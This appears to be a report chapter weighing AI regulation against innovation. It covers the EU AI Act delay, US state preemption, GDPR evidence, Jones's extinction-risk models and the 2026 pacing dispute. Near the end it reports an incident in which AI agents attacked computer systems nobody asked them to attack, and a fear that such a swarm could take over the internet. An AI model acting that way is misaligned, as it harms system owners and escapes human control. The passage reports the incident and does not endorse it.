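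One calculation can weigh the risk of delaying a good program against the risk of adopting a bad one. Suppose a new screening program is either as good as the Swedish one or so bad that it lowers detection to 60% for a year before anyone notices. With 700 cancers per 100,000 women, the bad program would miss about 97 more than ordinary reading. If a check always exposes a bad program, a year-long check prevents more missed cancers than it causes only when the chance of a bad program is above roughly one in three. A one-month check causes about four missed cancers when the program is good, so it is worthwhile when that chance is above 4%. It is therefore often more useful to argue about how long a test should take than about whether to test.

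### Waiting for the rules: the EU's Digital Omnibus

A rule can slow innovation before it applies to anyone. Suppose a bank could build a loan-assessment system now but might have to rebuild half of it next year, once officials explain what the law requires. If the likely cost of rebuilding is more than the system would earn in that year, the bank will wait. Uncertainty has this effect only if the spending is hard to undo and the bank expects an answer reasonably soon. If it expects no answer, it gains little by waiting.

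A law can also reduce uncertainty, and one of the Commission's stated aims for the AI Act was to give investors legal certainty. But when the Commission consulted on its plans in 2020, at least 74 of 408 position papers contained complaints that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work, while at least 46 mentioned compliance costs.

Some of the uncertainty lasted after the law passed. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The law presumes that a company following the officially published standards complies with the corresponding duties. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

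The European Commission responded by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission argued that the missing standards and delays in appointing national authorities could raise compliance costs significantly and slow innovation. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave the package final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties were delayed by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by twelve months for systems inside other products. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the package simplified duties for smaller organisations.

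Neither side has much reason to be satisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give Brussels more time. In March, Bonefeld-Dahl had asked for lighter treatment of machinery and medical devices, which strict product laws already cover, as well as a postponement. People who want the protections can object that software for sorting CVs and assessing loans will now operate until December 2027 without the checks that lawmakers agreed in 2024.

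The postponement was defensible, because without standards many firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the rules required. But it helps only if the standards bodies use the time to finish the standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If these are not ready by December 2027, the EU will again have to choose between postponing the rules and enforcing them without standards, and companies that prepared early may conclude that they should have waited.

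### Fifty states and one market

In the United States, critics complain more about the number of legislatures making rules than about missing details. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that a company operating in all fifty states must in effect follow the strictest state's law. They count more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025. Most bills fail, however. Levine reports that fewer than 100 of the more than 600 introduced in 2024 became law. Many of the state laws in Levine's survey only ordered studies or dealt with fake images.

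Crenshaw and Richards also estimate the economic cost of what critics call the "patchwork" of state laws. They took a think tank's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would lower productivity in the state by 1% and applied it to the whole country. A decline of that size could mean a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output by 2030. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 1% figure, which is a forecast about a law that Colorado has since replaced. More fundamentally, the calculation measures the cost of a strict rule rather than of conflicting ones, because there would be no patchwork if every state had Colorado's law.

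The Chamber's survey is more directly relevant. In it, 65% of small businesses said they worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local laws, and a third said they would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California. These are owners' predictions, and some owners would probably find the rules less burdensome than they feared.

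Conflict between state laws would itself slow AI only if states demanded things that one product or one report could not satisfy. California's and New York's laws on frontier models are broadly similar, so a developer can reuse most of its paperwork. But an employer could not use the same hiring process in two states if one required it to record applicants' ethnicity to test software for bias and the other forbade recording it.

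The usual proposal for ending the patchwork of state AI laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Opponents objected that Congress would take away state protections without replacing them.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order did not void any, since the government would still have to win in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer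 protection law, sought comment on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC said the agency lacked this power too, according to Broadband Breakfast.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the question back to Congress with a draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

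The leading bill is now the same two members' FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stricter than the federal one survive. Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by the end of November, and the question goes to a Democratic House in January.

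A federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force, would do little for the Chamber. If companies that sell nationwide follow the strictest state's law, a floor would save them almost nothing. It could also add uncertainty, because somebody would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. A federal ceiling would remove the conflict, but it would also stop states from acting on a danger that Congress had overlooked.

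### Products that stay away

A company can avoid a rule by keeping its product out of the place where the rule applies. Levine writes that the AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe. In the 2020 consultation, the US Chamber had warned that small firms would avoid "high risk" areas or "deploy their solutions abroad".

The AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a Paris firm that moves to Texas escapes it only by giving up its European customers. Moving makes more sense when a rule governs where research or training takes place. A firm may instead withhold a product from the EU if complying would cost more than the product would earn there. This is more likely for a small firm's specialised tool than for a large developer's chatbot in a market of 440 million consumers.

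How much users lose from a delay depends on what else they can buy. Hardly anyone is worse off if a chatbot reaches Berlin six months late when three similar ones are already on sale. But if a cancer-screening system with no comparable alternative is delayed by six months, about 23 more cancers would probably go undetected where 100,000 women attend screening each year, based on the earlier calculation.

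Levine also points out that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as Europe's top seven, and that American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital than EU start-ups in 2023. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it did not cause the 2023 investment gap, and the twentyfold difference in company value must have taken much longer to develop. Levine also blames the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, long enough for economists to look for its effects.

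## What happened to innovation after rules were adopted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, two years after lawmakers passed it. Firms need a legal basis, such as consent, to use people's personal data, and must let people see, correct and delete it. Violators can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Like the AI Act, the GDPR covers foreign firms that serve Europeans, and it set general duties before anyone knew what would satisfy them. Economists have since estimated its effects on investment, profits and new products.

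### Investment after the GDPR

Any fall in investment in European start-ups after May 2018 might have happened without the GDPR. Economists therefore usually estimate the law's effect using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a place with the law to the change over the same years in a similar place without it. Suppose American investors financed 100 European start-ups a year before the law and 110 afterwards, while the number of American start-ups they financed rose from 100 to 130. European deals grew by 20 fewer than American ones, so the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 20 European deals a year. This estimate is correct only if both numbers would have grown equally without the law.

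Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* A privacy law should matter most to start-ups that depend on data, so they checked whether Europe fell further behind the United States in data-heavy industries than in others. The comparison cancels out anything that held back all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. In deals from 2014 to 2019, they found a relative fall of 19.2% in financing rounds with US investors but no EU ones.

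The 19.2% fall covers only the rounds that Americans financed without a European partner in the industries most exposed to the law, not European venture capital as a whole. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues (April 2025) made the simpler comparison between the EU and the United States. The number of European deals led by US investors fell by about 21%, but Americans more often joined rounds that Europeans led, which made up for some of the loss. Deals by EU investors fell by an estimated 13%, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

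*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the earlier version by its publisher, the US research organisation NBER, puts the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. New ventures and those that depended on data lost the most. American investors' retreat eased over time, which suggests that they were partly reacting to an unfamiliar law. The data end in 2019, so they can't show whether the retreat continued to ease. They also measure investment rather than results, and nobody knows how many of the start-ups that missed out would have built something useful.

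### Profits and products after the GDPR

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) gives a widely quoted estimate of the GDPR's cost. It covered companies in 61 countries and found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% among those exposed to the law. Two of the three authors later revised the work for publication, and most of the effect disappeared.

Frey and Presidente's published paper, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), studied 276,638 firms with patents in 31 non-EU countries. It compared firms in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with firms in industries that sold little, allowing for changes in the European economy. Across all the firms, it found no significant effect of the EU's privacy law on profits or sales. Among information and communications firms, greater exposure to European consumers was associated with 2.1%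 lower profits but no change in sales, so the law seems to have raised costs without driving customers away.

Much of the cost was probably temporary. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, and the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They found signs that smaller companies suffered more, but their data are skewed towards large, old firms and so provide limited evidence about start-ups.

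The largest estimated losses are in mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The departures may not have mattered much, because developers will first withdraw the apps they know have few users. The drop in new apps matters more, since developers cannot tell in advance which will succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%.

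Janßen and colleagues then used a model of the app market to estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run. This estimate does not include the value of privacy, although apps did become less intrusive after the law, partly continuing an earlier trend.

The app study's weakness is that it has almost no clearly unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any app that processes Europeans' data, wherever its developer lives. The estimates therefore depend heavily on timing. If Google had tightened its own rules in the same months, the result would have looked much the same. But in the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So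 the law did lead developers to withdraw some products, even if it did not cause the whole fall.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the GDPR hurt some kinds of innovation. Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that the economic literature largely, though not universally, documents harm to firms. How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. The GDPR affected nearly every firm that used personal data, including developers who worked alone. The AI Act's high-risk duties will also impose fixed costs on many small suppliers, so the GDPR gives good reason to worry about that law's effect on new firms. California's heavier duties fall only on very large developers, so what happened to small apps under the GDPR is weak evidence about the effects of those duties.

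### Patents after the AI Act proposal

Researchers have had much less time to study the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Most estimates therefore concern how companies behaved when they expected the law, and companies may behave differently once those duties apply.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a paper from a research centre at the London School of Economics, used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. About 102,000 of these concerned core AI methods such as neural networks. They found no absolute decline in European AI patenting after the proposal. In fact, it grew faster than American patenting at the same office, but the EU did worse when they looked at spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of the economy:

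| Measure | Years compared | Change in EU | Change in US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI patent applications | 2016–20 average with 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% |
| R&D spending as a share of GDP | 2018–20 average with 2021–23 average | +4.4% | +10.5% |

The patent figures end in 2021, and firms must have begun work on many of the inventions they patented that year before the Act was proposed in April. Patenting grew by 102.3% in the rest of the world, slightly more than in the EU. The R&D spending figures cover the whole economy, not just AI, and the American lead had been widening since 2005, with no acceleration in 2021. Neither comparison gives critics of the Act much support. But the field was growing so quickly that a law could prevent a good deal of research while the total continued to rise, so the absence of an absolute decline is a low standard.

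Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, a method in which they combined several countries in the proportions that best matched the EU's past, then checked whether the EU diverged from this mixture after the law. The United States made up about half of the mixture, with smaller shares from Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. In 2021 the EU scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the mixture on the paper's measure of AI patenting.

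To test whether chance could explain such a gap, the researchers repeated the analysis eleven times, each time pretending that a different country had adopted the law. The EU's result ranked seventh out of twelve, a p-value of 0.58. A p-value usually has to be below 0.05 to rule out chance, but with only twelve results, even the most extreme would have had a p-value of one in twelve, or about 0.08. Because the test could not have met the usual standard whatever the AI Act's effect, its result is not evidence that the Act was harmless.

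The paper's claim about brain drain is also weaker than it looks, because patent records give an inventor's current country of residence. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that talent flows towards Europe because, in 2022, EU applicants filed about 98 AI patents for work done by inventors in the United States, while US applicants filed about 77 for work done in the EU. A researcher who leaves Paris for a job at a Californian company is counted as an inventor in the United States, so the comparison misses the emigration that worries European politicians.

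### The 2% estimate

The paper's best-known result is about the long-standing gap between European and American R&D spending. It is also the paper's most general evidence about regulation, since it covers 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and is not limited to AI. Tomić and Dragičević estimated how closely R&D spending followed six national characteristics, then calculated how much of the gap each could explain. Regulatory strictness explained 1.7%, with a margin of error from below zero to 9.7%. The fragmentation of Europe's capital markets explained 51%, the mix of industries 48% and public research spending 34%.

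These shares add up to more than 130% because the characteristics overlap, so regulation's 2% is not a separate part of a whole. The estimate also partly uses R&D spending to explain R&D spending, since the total includes public research. More importantly, the paper measures strictness by an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers how freely firms can enter and compete in a market. A country could score well on that index while imposing heavy duties on AI.

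The estimate is still evidence against blaming regulation for most of Europe's lag in research. In 2023 the gap in R&D spending was 1.4% of GDP. If regulation explained 1.7% of that gap, removing the difference in strictness would raise European R&D by about 0.02% of GDP. Even at the top of the margin of error, the gain would be about 0.14% of GDP. This agrees with Bradford's argument that capital and fragmented markets matter more. But a law that has little effect on total R&D can still stop a particular firm from starting.

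### New firms and medical devices

Company records are less reassuring than patents. A difference-in-differences analysis of more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 and listed in Crunchbase, a commercial database, found that the number of new firms in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021. The result held in several further checks, including some that used data from the rest of the world. Similar checks for the GDPR found only a slight, temporary effect on AI start-ups.

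The timing fits the idea that founders and investors expected a costly law and went elsewhere or waited. But the comparison depends on the assumption that AI start-ups in the EU and the United States would otherwise have grown at similar rates. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a boom in the United States, where its developer, its main rivals and most of their investors were based. If new American firms multiplied for that reason, it would be wrong to attribute Europe's slower growth to the AI Act. Separate figures for 2021 and early 2022, before the boom, would be more convincing.

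In healthcare, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, related patent filings and venture capital over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced. The exception was OECD data, in which the EU and non-EU averages differed. That difference could have existed before the Act, so it does not show that the Act caused it.

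A finding of no significant change can mean that nothing happened or that the data were too sparse to reveal it. Medical devices are also an unusual case. Because they take years to develop, many that reached the market soon after April 2021 were already well advanced when the Commission published its proposal. Their makers already worked under strict product laws, so further checks may have changed their plans less than they would change those of a previously unregulated firm.

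All three results could be correct, because they measure different things. A large company may keep patenting AI methods because it can use them anywhere in the world, while a founder decides not to open a firm in Milan that would sell CV-sorting software to European employers. Neither decision has much to do with whether a hospital supplier gets approval for a scanner it designed in 2019. The data also end at different times, in 2021 for the patent comparison and 2023 for the start-up records. The evidence on whether the AI Act has harmed innovation therefore differs between research, new firms and medical products, and none of it yet includes the effect of the high-risk duties.

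### The Porter hypothesis

The Porter hypothesis is the idea that a well-designed rule can repay its cost by prompting firms to innovate. The weak version says only that regulation prompts some innovation. The strong version says that the innovation is worth more to firms than compliance costs them, so regulation leaves them more competitive.

The weak version has reasonable support. Tomić and Dragičević cite research that found carbon pricing moved patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technology. Frey and Presidente found that firms outside the EU that relied on European digital suppliers spent more on R&D and filed more privacy patents after the GDPR. One patent from this period describes a "Data Consent Manager", a program that tracks people's consent to share their data. But the firms' total patents did not change significantly, so the law seems to have redirected invention rather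 than increased it. Whether that is a gain depends on how much people value the privacy technology compared with what the inventors would otherwise have made.

Evidence for the strong version is much thinner. The firms that increased their privacy patenting also lost profits, the opposite of what the strong version predicts. They might recover those profits later, especially if other countries copy the European law and rival firms have to catch up. Brazil, Canada and South Korea have already passed similar laws. So far, nobody in this literature has shown that the GDPR left the firms it governs better off.

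Tomić and Dragičević are more optimistic, arguing that the EU's rules, combined with public money, encouraged innovation. Green patents grew by 20.2% in the EU after the European Green Deal, a package of climate laws and spending from 2019, but by only 3.2% in the United States. However, the EU already led in green technology, and the package included a €1 trillion investment plan. The AI Act was also accompanied by a €43 billion programme for computer chips. In both cases, Tomić and Dragičević found that regulation and public spending moved together too closely for them to separate the effects. A government that adopted the same rules without the spending would therefore have no reason to expect the same result.

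The GDPR is a better test because it came without a large programme of subsidies. After the law, patents on privacy technology grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. When Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents they considered high-quality, growth was 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. They concluded that the law had filtered out weak patents while encouraging good ones. They defined a high-quality patent as one with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. An equally good patent would therefore count if its team came from Paris, Berlin and Brussels but not if it came from Boston, Austin and Seattle. The result may simply mean that Europeans began to work across borders more often.

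The weak version is still encouraging for AI safety, because a rule that requires testing gives people a reason to invent faster tests. But the evidence from carbon prices and privacy law cannot establish that future research will produce them.

### Uncertainty or rules

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that firms can cope with rules but not with uncertainty about them. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they write that the evidence on regulation is mixed, while the evidence that uncertainty holds back innovation is fairly consistent. They warn that President Trump's attempt to challenge state AI laws in court could itself slow innovation, because companies would not know which laws would survive.

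In the United States, the first firm to introduce a new category of medical device spends about a third longer in the approval process than the firms that follow. The delay shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance, which suggests that at least part of it comes from uncertainty about what the regulator wants, and not only from the difficulty of assessing a new kind of device.

The GDPR evidence partly fits the idea that uncertainty about a new law causes temporary harm. In Frey and Presidente's data, profits began to fall in 2017, before the law was enforceable, and the effect was no longer significant from 2019. American investors also returned to some extent as the law became familiar. But one-off compliance costs would produce the same pattern. A firm that bought a new computer system in 2017 to comply would report lower profits that year and normal profits later, even if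 the law were perfectly clear.

European AI patenting, however, grew quickly while officials were drafting the AI Act, which is evidence against the view that uncertainty about the law strongly discouraged research. Tomić and Dragičević even suggest that firms responded positively to the growing number of European policy documents on AI. Their statistical support for this is poor, because their count of documents can only rise and so will tend to track patenting in any fast-growing technology. Officials may also have written more about AI because firms were inventing more of it.

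Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen probably overstate the contrast between uncertainty and regulation. Some of their evidence concerns other kinds of uncertainty, such as doubt about what central banks will do. They also repeat a finding that the GDPR cut profits by 8%, which the published version of that study had dropped two years earlier. They cite no study that measures the damage from uncertainty and the damage from rules on the same scale, which is needed to show that uncertainty does "far more" damage. A clear rule can also be worse than a vague one. For example, a ban on AI in hospitals would be clear to every company, but it would stop them from selling AI cancer-screening systems to hospitals.

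Their practical advice is still sound despite these objections. Guidance on how to comply with an existing duty lowers firms' costs without removing any protection, so a government can adopt it whatever its view of the larger dispute. They also recommend pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The decision is harder when the only quick way to reduce uncertainty is to weaken or abandon a rule. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rule would have prevented, which the evidence on uncertainty does not show.

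### Harm avoided

None of these studies measures how much harm the rules prevented. Frey and Presidente say that they leave out the benefits to people who care about their privacy. Janßen and colleagues say that the GDPR's privacy benefits, whatever they are, came at a substantial cost. Johnson found some objective improvements in privacy and some useful surveys, but describes the effect on consumers' welfare as elusive. These researchers chose outcomes that companies and patent offices record, which don't include data leaks that were prevented.

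This makes the evidence lopsided. A legislator can read that entry of new apps fell by 47.2% but will find no matching figure for the people whom the law spared from intrusive tracking. It would be a mistake to treat that figure as zero, or to assume that it is large enough to justify the loss of apps, since a badly designed rule can destroy products without protecting anyone.

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so they have had little chance to prevent harm. Researchers could measure some of the benefits by sending employers matched pairs of invented CVs before and after the duties begin, and checking whether hiring software treats them more fairly. Counting reported incidents would be less reliable, because a law that requires firms to report failures will raise the number on record even if the actual number falls.

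It is almost impossible to measure after the fact whether a rule reduced catastrophic risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, and a safety rule cuts it in half. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% without the rule and 99.5% with it. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the rule had worked, although by then they might have a fairly good estimate of how many start-ups had been lost because of it.

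## How much growth or delay safety is worth

Economists have to reason from assumptions because nobody can observe how much a rule has reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used a model simple enough to solve by hand to ask how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

### Jones's stopping rule

Suppose an advanced AI raises consumption per person, c, at a rate g for each year it runs, and each of those years also brings a chance δ (delta) of human extinction. Society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI before switching it off for good, and survivors keep the consumption level they have reached. If consumption today is c₀, consumption after T years is c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT).

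Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from a year of consuming c, and let death have a utility of zero. Society wants to maximize expected utility, which is the chance of survival multiplied by u(c). Population size and the weight society gives to future years multiply the costs and benefits equally, so they do not affect the best T.

One more year of AI costs a chance δ of losing u(c). In return, consumption grows by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility. Society should continue while g × c × u′(c) is larger than δ × u(c), and stop when they are equal. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping condition:

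v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar. Society should run the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ.

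How fast v(c) rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a maximum. For this case, with today's consumption set at 1, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a person's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7.

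### The same AI at two levels of risk

Jones assumes that g is 10%, five times the growth rate the United States has averaged over 150 years. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v(c) rises from 6 to 10.

Under log utility, v(c) is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, so it reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4 and consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 57% above today's level. Consumption reaches that level in four and a half years, and society accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

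| γ | Years of use if δ = 1% | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. Jones sets the value of life today at 6 for every γ, which is already above 5, so society should stop at once whatever γ is. The break-even risk is g/6, or about 1.7% a year. In this model, γ affects how long to run an AI that is worth starting, but not whether to start it.

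Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and experts disagree by much more than the difference between 1% and 2%. A government therefore cannot use the model to determine whether to stop. The model does show that anyone who confidently recommends stopping or continuing is relying on an estimate of δ, whether or not they state it.

 

The value of 6 is also an average. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American and has a γ of 2 would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, because extra consumption still benefits them greatly. They would want to start the AI at any annual risk below 4%. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing than richer people to accept the risk. But the model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same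 danger for a much smaller benefit.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones assumes that adopting the AI carries a one-off risk of extinction and asks how large a risk society should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If γ is 2, an AI that raises growth to 10% justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even an AI that provided infinite consumption immediately would justify only 7.1%, because wellbeing has a maximum and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it.

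The acceptable risk with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% if the AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

This is because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate reduces expected future wellbeing by another 1% a year. At the combined rate of 2%, a constant level of wellbeing has a present value of 50 years of that wellbeing. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises the present value to about 67 years. A society could accept a 25% chance of losing those 67 years and still expect as much as before. Faster growth accounts for the other four percentage points of acceptable risk.

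This is a serious argument for taking risks, but it compares having the AI with never having it. A society that waited ten years for a safer version would still get the cures, but ten years later, which would be terrible for those who died in the meantime. Specialised drug-discovery programs might also provide some of the cures without the danger. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has reduced the risk.

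Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even a low chance of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and that society may do better to forgo the most capable AI if it cannot eliminate the risk. The second conclusion can reverse if utility has no upper limit, but even then society should pay a lot to reduce the risk. However, being willing to pay for safety research does not make it effective, so a government also needs to know what the money will achieve.

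### Learning before committing

Jones assumes that society knows the risk from the start, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a society that learns about the risk over time. They found that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. They also found that if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption.

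Faster growth in AI's power can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose a bank can adopt an AI system now or wait a year to find out whether it is dangerous. Adopting now produces an extra €10 million this year. But there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case the bank will not be able to remove it in time, and next year it will do net damage equal to eight times that year's productivity gain. If the technology does not improve, the expected damage is €8 million, so early adoption is worthwhile. If the technology doubles in power, the expected damage is €16 million, and it is better to wait. Waiting still costs only this year's €10 million, because if the system proves safe, the bank gets next year's larger gain either way.

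The result holds only if harm grows with the gains. If a better version of a program did no more harm than the old one, faster progress would not create this reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that firms adopt AI inefficiently when other people bear some of the damage it causes. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but generally does not fully solve this. That makes sense if AI is more dangerous in some uses than in others, since a limit strict enough for power stations would be needlessly strict for advertising.

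Besides reducing productivity, waiting slows learning if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in a model by another economist, Joshua Gans, learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. For example, a company may discover a chatbot's faults only after thousands of customers have used it. But relying on customers' use to reveal faults would be reckless if those faults could kill them.

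### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by expanding it and by waiting. Nobody can reverse an expansion, but waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or keeps an outsized share of the gains.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can expand the technology in each period. A regulator might let a developer double the computing power behind its largest model this year, then raise the cap if tests go well or hold it if they reveal a danger. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes without paying a tax or penalty.

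The freedom to go slower than the limit is useful because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm still chooses to go slower, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that the limit gives the best possible worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however much more it likes risk. Society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, using only its own information.

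They also proved that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will never have reason to switch to another policy later. That matters because a firm may ignore a rule it expects the government to drop.

However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information, and a regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high. The proof also assumes that the regulator can measure the level of a technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the limit, and the choice of who sets it, to "democratic deliberation". In June 2026, they thought AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

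### The pacing dispute of 2026

Within weeks, many people building AI were asking for a way to slow it down. In early July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models to gain time for safety work. The employees wanted the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

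In September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar one might be able to take over the internet.

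Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that with current models an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

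Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). The White House pushed back. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that companies could slow down by themselves and that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them.

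A company can choose to slow down, but if it does so alone, it may lose customers to rivals. Liability would apply to all companies, but it works poorly against catastrophes.

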